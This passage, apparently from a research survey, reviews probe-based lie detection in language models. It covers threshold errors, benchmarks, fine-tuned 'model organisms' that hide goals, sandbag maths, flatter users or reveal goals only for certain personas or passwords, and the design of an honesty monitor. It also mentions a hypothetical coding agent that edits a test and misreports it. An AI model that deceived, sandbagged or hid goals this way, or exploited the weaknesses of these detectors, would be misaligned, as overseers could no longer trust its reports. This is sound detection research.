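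Pooling can set the threshold too low. Suppose that 97 of 100 ordinary replies are 100 tokens long, with token scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. The other three are five tokens long and average 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The short replies contribute only 15 of the 9,715 tokens, so the pooled threshold is about 0.4. All three short replies score above it, which gives a false-positive rate of 3%. A rate of 1% requires a threshold just above 0.7. A lie with a score of 0.5 would count as caught at the pooled threshold but not at the correct one.

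The correction leaves AUROC unchanged because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate depends almost entirely on the few honest replies with the highest scores. For example, in a test with 100 lies and 100 honest replies, 98 of the honest replies might score below every lie, while the other two score above 80 of the lies and below the remaining 20. The lie then scores higher in 9,840 of the 10,000 pairs, so AUROC is 0.984. But at a 1% false-positive rate the threshold can flag only one honest reply, so it catches only 20 lies. A threshold that flags both high-scoring honest replies can catch all 100.

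*AgentDecept* (2026) tested AI agents under pressure. Its probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979, but caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. The researchers replayed transcripts of the Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and the probe read that model's activations instead of Gemini's. The AUROC therefore shows that the transcripts contained evidence of falsification, but not that the probe detected what Gemini believed.

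Recall at such a strict threshold also varies between replications. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) rebuilt the same kind of probe and measured an AUROC of 0.963 and a recall of 86.7% on the role-play test. According to Cooney and colleagues, the original study noted that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter recall. The 73.2% figure is the best available correction, but a different sample of ordinary text could change it.

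Even a correct threshold guarantees the 1% false positive rate only on text like Alpaca's. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that their probe fired much less on Alpaca than on honest replies in the deception scenarios, and suggested that it partly detects text related to deception. The probe could therefore flag an honest agent under investigation far more often than one doing an ordinary task such as writing recipes.

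### Liars' Bench

Most early tests used lies that resemble the training prompts. *Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, widened the range to six settings. In one, a prompt instructs the model to lie. In another, the researchers trained models to do badly on reading questions when a trigger phrase appears. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), by Moustafa, Feser and Mai, tested probes on the other four settings, using Mistral Small 3.1. The table gives AUROC for a logistic probe at two depths in the model.

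| Setting | The lie | One-fifth of the way through | Two-thirds of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Told to persuade the user, the model claims to be something it is not, such as human | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Gender secret | A model trained to know the user's gender denies knowing it | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Harm-pressure choice | The model picks a wrong answer to a question about a biological or cyber hazard | 0.64 | 0.31 |
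| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model denies knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The original study's results were similarly weak. Cooney and colleagues summarise them as near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings, for both contrastive probes and a detector that uses answers to unrelated questions. In the knowledge-report setting, Moustafa and colleagues cite an original AUROC of 0.12 for Llama 3.3 70B.

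A score of 0.12 means that the probe ranks lies as more honest than honest answers in 88% of pairs. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way to a plain fabrication. The lies in this setting are denials in response to dangerous questions, so a simpler possibility is that the probe scores them as honest because they resemble the refusals of a well-behaved assistant. Probes trained and tested within the knowledge-report setting reached about 0.95, so the activations do separate lies from honest answers, but these probes might also be detecting denials.

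Some of the labels are also unreliable. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the hazard questions behind the harm-pressure choice setting, and it judged that about 30% had a wrong, ambiguous or missing answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, it disagreed with the label on 34% of responses labelled lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checker made mistakes too, but labelling errors on this scale would make a good detector look worse than it is. Those errors cannot explain the failures on gender secrets or on knowledge reports.

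### Matching the instructions to the lie

If a probe learns from its instructions, better instructions might improve it. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instruction pairs, facts, layers and token choices. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and none of the other three accounted for more than 3%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

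They then wrote a pair for each of 16 kinds of deception. In the concealment pair, for example, one tells the model to be open about the basis for its claims, and the other tells it to hide how it knows things. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets, including some from Liars' Bench and the MASK benchmark.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original instruction pair | 0.689 |
| One pair for all datasets, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
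| Best of the 16 pairs for each dataset, chosen after testing | 0.797 |

The improvement of 0.108 between the top and bottom rows is an upper limit, because the highest of 16 scores on the same data is partly due to luck, and someone monitoring a model does not know in advance which kind of lie it will tell. The realistic gain for a single probe was 0.032.

Luck explains only part of the ceiling. When Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases. The gains were uneven. On MASK questions about well-known facts, instructions about lying under pressure raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697, but in the convincing game the original pair already scored 0.984.

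Cooney and colleagues trained a single detector on the more varied instructions, and its median balanced accuracy on their own set of prompted lies was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original method. So targeted pairs are useful mainly to someone who already knows which lie to look for.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. Probes trained on text in several styles averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not been trained on. Deception had at first seemed harder to detect in the larger models, but this pattern disappeared with the more varied training data.

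Probes limited to a single direction scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes that used five or more dimensions recovered the signal. Kumar also ruled out that the probes merely measure the model's uncertainty, since removing its effect changed AUROC by at most 0.004. The style results show that broader training can fix one known weakness, but not that it will prepare a probe for a kind of lie missing from the training data. The probes also failed to transfer between subject areas.

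### Misleading without lying

A model can mislead with true statements, which a detector of false statements would not catch. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) illustrates this with the American court case *Bronston v. United States*. An examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company once had one in Zurich. His answer was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had a personal account.

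Berger first tested whether models can choose answers that mislead without lying. Each of 97 questions came with an honest reply, a lie and a misleading reply. For a question about what a hippopotamus eats, the honest reply was that it is a herbivore, the lie was that it is a carnivore, and the misleading reply was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. With two worked examples in the prompt and an instruction to deceive without lying, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading reply 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B chose it 67 times. Mistral 7B chose it only 22 times, fewer than expected by chance.

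Berger then trained truth probes on true and false statements and applied them to all three replies. One version of each probe was trained on bare statements, and the other on statements given as answers to questions in a chat. The table gives the share of replies that each probe flagged.

| Model and training | Lies | Misleading replies | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, bare statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
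| Llama, chat | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma, bare statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma, chat | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral, bare statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, chat | 65% | 82% | 19% |

The probes trained on bare statements missed about half of the misleading replies, which is evidence against Smith and colleagues' claim that detecting known falsehoods is enough. The chat versions did better, but the reason is unclear because many of the misleading replies do not answer the question, and a probe could respond to that. Berger also inserted the replies in this part of the experiment without any instruction to deceive, so the probes measured how the models process misleading text, not whether they intend to mislead.

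Contrastive probes might do better here because they target the intent rather than the falsehood. *AgentDecept* provides some evidence. Its combined detector for falsification, concealment and equivocation had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% of cases at a 2% false-positive rate, compared with 56.8% for falsification alone. Most of the positive cases were falsifications, so the combined score is weak evidence of how well the detector catches the subtler forms.

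Moustafa and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training probes on omissions. Probes trained on omissions were the best of five versions on the knowledge reports at both depths, but those trained on a mixture of fabrications, exaggerations and omissions were not the best on any dataset.

### Whether an instructed lie is only a performance

A more basic objection is that a model told to deceive may only be playing a role, as Smith and colleagues suspected of Gemini in the Secret Service scenario. They also asked Google's models whether prompts from the MASK benchmark were likely to occur in real use. Most of the models found most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from actual applications. Asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not consider whether a prompt is realistic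 until someone asks, but the same doubt applies to the insider-trading test, in which a prompt gives the model an elaborate role as a trading bot.

Smith and colleagues also found that an apparent lie can come from following instructions. In an early version of the harm-pressure setting, the user says that a correct answer will help build a biological weapon and demands a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would have left out this explanation. The wrong letter seems to have been a way to refuse while still obeying the demand for a letter, although Smith and colleagues allow that Gemma may have tried to deceive the user and failed to suppress the disclaimer.

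One reply is to define a lie without reference to what the character believes. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count any statement that contradicts the default assistant's consistent answer as a lie, because users see the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for producing it. They had three models answer questions as 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and as a helpful assistant. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, both answers followed the character's prompt.

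They also built a test in which telling the truth breaks an instruction. A prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe is tested on the correct "(13)" and the incorrect "[11]", which follows the bracket instruction. The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers as more honest than false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe trained on | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
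|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts, plus prompts that demand wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first three probes seem to rely partly on whether the reply does what the prompt asks. Natarajan and colleagues saw a similar error when a model played a Boeing spokesperson whose job was to protect the company. The original probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive, but a probe trained with instructions about overt lying did not.

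*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also recommends training truth probes on both compliant and deceptive contexts where labelled examples exist. If a probe is trained without deceptive contexts, a score below chance does not show that the model no longer represents the truth.

Von Klinski and colleagues designed the probe in the last row to avoid this problem. Its training data include questions where the model is told to give the wrong answer, and the researchers labeled each answer by whether it is true. The perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising. But the training data contained no flat-earther or medieval-physician characters, so the score of 0.976 is good evidence that a probe can recover the assistant's answer during role-play. That score does not answer Smith and colleagues' question about intent, because a flat-earther who says that the Earth is round is being insincere.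 A probe that flags that answer is wrong about the assistant's belief but may be right about the character's.

Another reply is to study deception that no prompt requests. In *Caught and Corrected*, a post from the company CapSen AI, Glover put four models in 48 scenarios where honesty was inconvenient, such as selling a battery with a known defect. The models often lied, though nothing told them to. Glover used the average difference between the activations for deceptive and honest responses as a probe. The probe separated the two kinds of response within each scenario, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97, so it was not just detecting differences between prompts.

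Adding the honest direction to the models' activations also raised the share of honest replies from at most 7% to between 77% and 99%, even when the prompt included an order to hide the problem. This suggests the direction influences what the models disclose. But the models still had assigned roles and could have treated the scenarios as fiction. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid assigned roles by testing politically motivated falsehoods from Qwen3.5 models, and their probes still detected the falsehoods well on the largest of these models.

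Smith and colleagues considered using the chain of thought to confirm that a model intends to deceive. They think an explicit statement of intent is generally unambiguous, but relying on such statements would miss every deception that the model does not write down. They see more promise in studying agents, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. For example, a coding agent might edit a test and then report that it changed nothing.

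Cooney and colleagues partly accept the objection. They use prompted lies mainly to compare detectors and rely on trained model organisms for stronger evidence of belief. The choice affects the results. All four of their detectors did better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie, but the probes did much worse on models trained to lie.

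## Detecting lies when the transcript does not reveal the belief

A reader can often recognise an instructed lie from the transcript alone, because the prompt contains the instruction and the false claim usually concerns a fact that anyone can look up. Neither clue is available when a model that researchers have trained to believe its user is a woman says, "I don't have any information about your gender." An ordinary assistant could say the same thing honestly. A reader can't tell the two apart from the conversation alone, so a detector that can must be using something about the model itself.

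Mallen and Belrose built the earliest testbed for this problem, a set of "quirky" models. They fine-tuned 24 models, with up to 12 billion parameters, to judge whether sums are correct as one of two characters. Alice is always right, while Bob believes that the first digit of every sum is one higher than it is. Given "3 + 29 = 42", the model should answer "True" as Bob and "False" as Alice.

Mallen and Belrose trained probes on Alice's easy sums and tested them on Bob's hard ones. A difference-in-means probe ranked correct sums above incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.89 for the model's own output on hard sums when it answered as Alice. The model therefore still represented much of the information about which sums were correct while answering as Bob, although some probes on later layers matched Bob's answers instead. Experiments on these models can test whether a model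 still represents the right answer when it gives a false one, but not whether it is lying. Bob's errors may be an automatic response to his name, and anyone can find them by checking the sum.

### Thirteen organisms and four detectors

Cooney and colleagues wanted models that hold a belief, use it, and deny it when asked. They tested four detectors, first on models told to lie and then on models trained to lie:

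- A reasoning judge. GPT-5.5 Pro reads the conversation and the chain of thought, but not the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model is lying from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.
- The contrastive probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, trained on the same statements after honest and deceptive instructions.
- A new "Did-You-Lie" probe. For its training data, a model says which country a city is in, under instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. The researchers ask whether it lied, and the probe reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no".
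- An unrelated-questions classifier. It asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie and looks for a pattern in the logit margins between "yes" and "no".

The last three detectors use a threshold that flags 1% of replies to everyday requests. This threshold was calculated without the error that inflated earlier recall figures.

All four detectors did better on more capable models when tested on instructed lies from 31 models with 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. Rank correlations between detector performance and a capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The judge's trend partly reflects which models write out their reasoning. The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.95 or higher on most of the stronger models but only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and the Gemma 2 and 3 models, which do not write a chain of thought by default and rank low on the index.

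For the second test, Cooney and colleagues designed seven kinds of model organism. One secretly assumes the user is a woman, and another assumes the user is a man. A third deliberately makes mistakes in mathematics when the question is in English. The other four invent citations about AI safety, flatter users who seem to work at Anthropic, deflect requests that could increase animal suffering, or promote themselves in comparisons with other models. They built each kind on both Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, then dropped one of the 14 models because it did not lie consistently, leaving 13.

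To train an organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described the hidden behaviour and told the model to reason about it openly but deny it in its replies. The base model answered about 2,000 questions under this prompt, and another model made small corrections. They then removed the prompt and fine-tuned the base model on the transcripts, so that the organism would behave the same way without instructions.

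They chose Qwen partly because the usual base model for such work, Llama 3.3 70B, gives unreliable self-descriptions. Llama reported having four behaviours it had not been trained in, concerning citations, flattery, animals and self-promotion, in 17.5 to 20% of answers. The two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. If a model reports goals it does not have, its denials are also poor evidence.

The researchers checked beliefs in two ways. They kept only responses whose reasoning expressed the belief, such as "I do know the user is female" before a denial. Since the training transcripts included reasoning, an organism could have learned to recite such lines without holding the belief, so the researchers also tested the gender and mathematics organisms on unfamiliar tasks. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, including one disguised as a hedge-fund interview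 puzzle. The gender organisms used their belief less often than the mathematics organisms did, as in the French translations above, but more reliably than earlier gender organisms, one of which was trained to believe that the user is female yet assumed a man 23% of the time. For the other four kinds of organism, the researchers checked only the reasoning.

Each organism then answered questions about its hidden behaviour and control questions about things it does not do. For example, a gender organism was asked whether it knew the user's gender and, as a control, whether it knew the user's age. The table gives median scores.

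| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The drop for the Did-You-Lie probe may be larger than the table suggests, because its separate scores on the two untrained Qwen models were 0.93 and 0.88. Both probes ranked the organisms' answers equally well, each with an AUROC of 0.75. The contrastive probe's near-chance balanced accuracy is therefore partly due to its threshold, which came from everyday requests and fit these conversations poorly.

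Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the gender organisms' system prompts to separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of the kind of lie. The contrastive probe and the unrelated-questions classifier had balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so they could not detect this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline on the fine-tuned organisms. They ran this control only for the gender secrets.

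The reasoning judge scored 0.82 on the organisms, far above the other detectors. The selection of test cases favored the judge, because every lie in the test came with reasoning that revealed the belief. Even so, it did worse than on instructed lies from the same base models, where it scored 0.97 and 0.95.

### The weak hope and the strong hope

Cooney and colleagues judge these results against two hopes for lie detection. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several. It can be useful even if it picks up general misbehaviour instead of lying, because investigators only need it to help them decide where to look. Under the strong hope, a detector supports confident statements about what a model believes, such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has goal G".

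Suppose a model denies having such a goal, and there is an even chance that it is lying. If a detector that catches 65% of lies and passes 65% of honest denials passes this one, the chance that the model has the goal falls only from 50% to 35% (0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.65)). To bring it down to 5%, the detector would need to classify both lies and honest denials correctly 95% of the time. Asking again helps only if the detector's errors are independent, and a detector that misses a lie once may well miss it every time.

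The argument for aiming at the strong hope is that a single harmful action can look like a mistake, whereas a model that knowingly holds a harmful goal is likely to try again. A model pursuing a complicated plan over many conversations may also need to be aware of its goal in most of them, which gives a detector more chances to catch it. The argument for the weak hope is that harm matters whatever the model believes, and that a model can have a bad goal without being aware of it, in which case its denial is sincere. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is far from achievable and that the weak hope is plausible.

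Even good scores on these model organisms would not establish the strong hope, because nobody trained the organisms to evade the detectors. A capable model that recognised the test might also tell lies there that are easier to detect than the ones it tells in deployment.

### A probe trained on many kinds of falsehood

Cooney and colleagues suggest improving the probe by having it read more than one layer. Hollinsworth and colleagues built such probes four months later and trained them on far more varied data. Narrow training data is a known weakness of probes. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, a report on a lie-detection contest, found that each of five linear probes significantly reversed its ranking on at least one dataset unlike its training data.

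Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on FIBS ("Falsehoods in Broad Settings"), a set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Every transcript contains either a contextual falsehood, which a reader can identify from the transcript alone, or an honest counterpart. They then tested the probes on what they call introspective falsehoods, which no one can label without knowing something about the particular model.

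About three-quarters of FIBS consists of existing conversations with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The label depends on the reply to that question.

| First answer | Reply to the follow-up | Knowing falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | "Yes" | No |
| Honest | "No" | Yes |
| Deceptive | "Yes" | Yes |
| Deceptive | "No" | No |

To succeed here, a probe has to combine whether the answer is "Yes" with whether the conversation is deceptive, because each appears equally often with both labels. The rest of the set includes lies that models told in games or under pressure, and cases where assistants misreported what a tool returned. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

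All their probes read six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. The simplest design fits a linear probe to each layer at one token and averages the results. The most flexible, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines information across the six layers and the tokens of the last exchange. On a 27-billion-parameter model, it has 7.6 million learned parameters, compared with about 31,000 for the six linear probes together. An intermediate design, called EFC, uses the average of the activations and how they vary together across tokens.

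In most tests, the researchers add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and write the model's reply for it, once as "Yes" and once as "No". They then compute

contrast = probe score with "Yes" − probe score with "No"

After a lie, "Yes" is the false reply, so the contrast, which is the "Yes" score minus the "No" score, should be high. The subtraction removes whatever raises both scores. Suppose an honest answer about fraud scores 0.6 with "Yes" and 0.7 with "No", while a lie about the weather scores 0.5 with "Yes" and 0.1 with "No". Judged by the "Yes" scores alone, the honest answer would seem more deceptive, but its contrast is −0.1 and the lie's is 0.4.

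The same question provides a baseline that needs no probe. This baseline, the self-report logit, is the model's output log-probability for "No" minus that for "Yes".

### Answers changed by a hint

For the first introspective test, Hollinsworth and colleagues used the hinted multiple-choice questions described earlier, on which the model had given the same letter in all ten neutral runs. The questions came from MMLU, and the hint was an answer key. The researchers sampled each hinted prompt up to 16 times until they had one answer that kept the original letter and one that switched. This gave 197 to 601 pairs for each of nine models. The visible answers never mentioned the key, and in the main test the researchers also removed the reasoning.

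A model may switch answers because it trusts the key, in which case its new answer is sincere. The follow-up question, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?", partly avoids this problem, because a "Yes" after a switch is false even if the key persuaded the model. The probe then detects a false claim about how the model reached its answer, rather than a false answer to the original question.

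On Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe and the self-report logit both had near-perfect AUROC. The probe did better than the logit on the smallest Qwen3.5 model and on two of the three Nemotron-3 models. On the larger models, at a threshold meant to flag 5% of honest answers, the axial probe caught 53 to 97% of lies and flagged at most 7% of honest answers. On the two smallest models, the axial and EFC probes flagged between 20% and 97% of honest answers.

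A probe could pass this test without detecting what the model originally believed. Both answers in a pair come from the same hinted prompt, so an answer that matches the hint is probably the one that switched, and the probe could succeed by detecting that match.

### What censored models know

Model organisms may lie in ways that ordinary models do not. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or distort certain political topics, so researchers can study falsehoods that nobody created for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* collected 90 questions on 12 such topics, including the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, along with more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention.

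The researchers first had to find out whether the models knew these facts. They sampled ten answers to each question and counted a fact as known if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it.

| Model | Facts stated normally | Facts stated with the best method | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 69% | 86% | Sixteen truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26% | 73% | Fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects |
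| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 92% | Sixteen truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt |

None of the methods supplied information about the censored topics, so the models must have learned the facts earlier. The examples in the prompt may work by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty, since ordinary chat examples also helped.

The models could also identify many of their own false answers. The researchers showed each Qwen3 model one of its answers as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. In a second version, they asked the model in the same conversation whether its last response contained anything inaccurate or biased. The table gives balanced accuracy, with an uncensored model for comparison.

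| Detector | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Uncensored GPT-4.1 mini | 92% | 96% |
| The same model, judging the answer as another's | 86% | 83% |
| The same model, asked about its last response | 75% | 34% |
| Contrastive probe | 71% | 83% |

The smaller model admitted to inaccuracy after 52% of its truthful answers and only 21% of its false ones, so the evidence of belief is weaker than the evidence of knowledge. Both models can identify the falsehood when they judge it from outside, but they do so under a different prompt from the one in which they stated it. While answering, a model may be repeating an official line out of habit. The probe's success on the smaller model is some evidence that the model represents the answer as false while giving it, though on the larger model the probe also flagged 43% of truthful answers.

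Hollinsworth and colleagues asked newer models the same 90 questions and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how deceptive each answer was. With the follow-up question, all their probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion or more parameters. The self-report logit's AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 across all the Qwen3.5 models, including the smallest, and reached 1.00 on Kimi K3. This is the study's clearest case of probes adding something to the output scores.

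The test used only answers that Haiku rated above 90 or below 10 out of 100, which excluded 81 to 92% of the answers. Each model's honest answers came from only 2 to 22 of the questions, so a probe might have improved its score by telling topics apart. The transcript does not reveal what the model believes, but a reader who knows the history can still recognize the falsehood, as GPT-4.1 mini's scores confirm. The researchers have in mind an overseer who has access only to models with the same censorship.

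### The same denial from different organisms

An outside fact-checker cannot look up a model's hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues took the seven model organisms that Cooney and colleagues built on Qwen 3.6 27B and added an eighth, which promotes a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs. They asked each organism about its own goal and the goals of the others. For example, "No, I don't invent citations" is a lie when it comes from the organism that invents citations, but honest when it comes from any of the others.

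The table compares the axial probe with the self-report logit. The researchers removed the chain of thought before taking either reading. The last two columns give the share of lies caught at a threshold that flags at most 2% of honest denials.

| Organism | AUROC, probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies caught, probe | Lies caught, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
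| Animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flattering researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invented citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Gender secret (male) | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Gender secret (female) | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
| Median | 0.91 | 0.91 | 40% | 39% |

The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms. But the self-report logit did as well overall, with a median of 0.913 compared with the probe's 0.908, and much better on the gender secrets, so the result gives no general reason to prefer activations. As with the logical arguments that Villuri and colleagues studied, much of the hidden information was already in the model's output scores, even though the organisms had learned to deny their goals in words. The probe did better on some organisms,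 such as the one that flatters researchers, so it might be more useful to combine the probe and the logit.

An organism's lies and honest denials concern different subjects, and its training focused on one of them, so a detector might partly respond to familiarity with the subject. To keep the subject constant, the researchers also compared denials of the same goal from two organisms, only one of which had it. The axial probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. These activations come from two differently trained models, so the probe might be detecting differences between the models, but familiarity with the subject and differences between models are unlikely to explain both results fully.

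The mathematics organism is harder to interpret, and it is the one Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect of not always holding its belief. Its reasoning tends to include statements like "I am trained to underperform", whereas a gender organism's includes "I know the user is male". They also tried an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It scored 0.80 on the mathematics organism, its lowest score among the eight organisms. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

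They take this rise as a sign that the example makes the organism believe in its goal and that the probe then detects the lie. But the example is a mathematics question that the organism answered wrongly on purpose, and the honest denials used for comparison follow no such answer. When the follow-up asks whether the model responded truthfully, the probe may simply be reacting to the wrong answer instead of the denial. The organism's 94% score on unfamiliar problems doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the organism thinks about underperforming while doing mathematics, not that it does so while answering questions about itself.

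### Why the two studies disagree

Cooney and colleagues found that probes mostly failed on these organisms, but Hollinsworth and colleagues describe theirs as highly effective. An appendix to the second study compares its axial probe with the Did-You-Lie probe on the seven shared kinds of organism. The scores are AUROCs, some read from a chart. In this comparison, the axial probe read the denial and its chain of thought, with no follow-up question.

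| Probe | Four AuditBench behaviours | Gender secrets | Mathematics | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie | about 0.74 | about 0.83 | about 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Single-layer linear, trained on FIBS | up to 0.80 | up to 0.92 | up to 0.79 | up to 0.86 |
| Axial, trained on FIBS | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The animal, citation, flattery and self-promotion organisms derive from AuditBench, an earlier collection. The linear probe figures are for the best of four layers in each column. With the best layer, the axial probe's more elaborate design accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.19 difference in medians. The rest could come from differences in the training data, the questions, the choice of honest answers or the base models, which Hollinsworth and colleagues did not separate. The base models differ because the earlier study averaged over organisms built on both Qwen versions. The chain of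 thought may also have helped on the gender secrets, where the axial probe scored 0.95 with it and 0.81 and 0.83 in the earlier test without it.

The comparison also bears on an explanation from Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, that detectors generalise badly because researchers train them on lies the model did not write itself. The FIBS probe did better than the Did-You-Lie probe, even though FIBS comes almost entirely from other models and the Did-You-Lie probe learned from each organism's own answers. So any harm from using other models' lies must have been smaller than the benefit of the other changes.

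Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The first study's main figures are balanced accuracies at a fixed threshold, and the second's are AUROCs. The axial probe catches 40% of lies while flagging about 2% of honest denials. That is a balanced accuracy of roughly 0.69, slightly above the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65. The axial probe also had an easier threshold, because the researchers set it using each organism's own honest denials. It ranks answers much better, but neither study has a detector that meets the strong hope.

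### A goal that another persona holds

The Bird Labs organism has its goal only with paying customers. A line at the end of the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise or a free customer. When asked about computer chips for AI, the organism recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers and in none to free customers. It told both groups that it had no hidden goal.

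The axial probe caught 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but, at the same threshold, only 2% of the denials to free customers. The AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.745. A separate test also suggests that the persona active with free customers believes its own denial. The researchers had trained the organism to reveal its goal when given a password, and it did so in 99 of 100 conversations with enterprise customers but only 1 of 100 with free ones.

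On that reading, the probe is right not to flag the denial, because the persona is not lying. The denial would still mislead an auditor, since the goal is in the model's weights and becomes active when one line of the prompt changes. The AUROC of 0.745 suggests that some trace of the goal remains with free customers, but it is too weak to catch many denials at a strict threshold. To conclude that a model has no hidden goal, an auditor would need probe readings from every persona that might hold one. Hollinsworth and colleagues consider the limited understanding of personas the main obstacle to using probes for ambitious pre-release audits.

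## Using internal disagreement to monitor honesty

A monitor has to judge answers as the model gives them, using little enough compute to check millions, whereas an auditor can spend days questioning one model before its release. Someone also has to decide what to do when the monitor flags an answer. A probe that reliably scores lies above honest answers in an experiment may be of little use as a monitor, because most answers in ordinary traffic are honest and many honest answers contradict something the model learned in training.

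### Building a flag from four conditions

Source probes, conflict probes and truth probes each confuse lies with some kind of honest answer. A monitor could make up for this by raising a flag only when four conditions hold together:

- The answer came from the prompt, according to a source probe.
- The answer that the model would have given from memory is still readable in its activations.
- The stated answer reads as false on a truth probe.
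- The user wanted the model's own view. A language model can judge this from the conversation alone.

The table applies the conditions to a model that answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, assuming that every reading is perfect.

| Why the model writes "Sydney" | From the prompt? | "Canberra" readable? | Reads as false? | Own view wanted? | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It agrees with a user against its own belief | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Raised |
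| It summarises an article that names Sydney | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not raised |
| A report that the capital has moved persuaded it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not raised |
| It never learned the capital and trusts a document | Yes | No | No | Yes | Not raised |
| Its output favours the more familiar city | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not raised |
| It has its own reason to mislead the user | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Missed |

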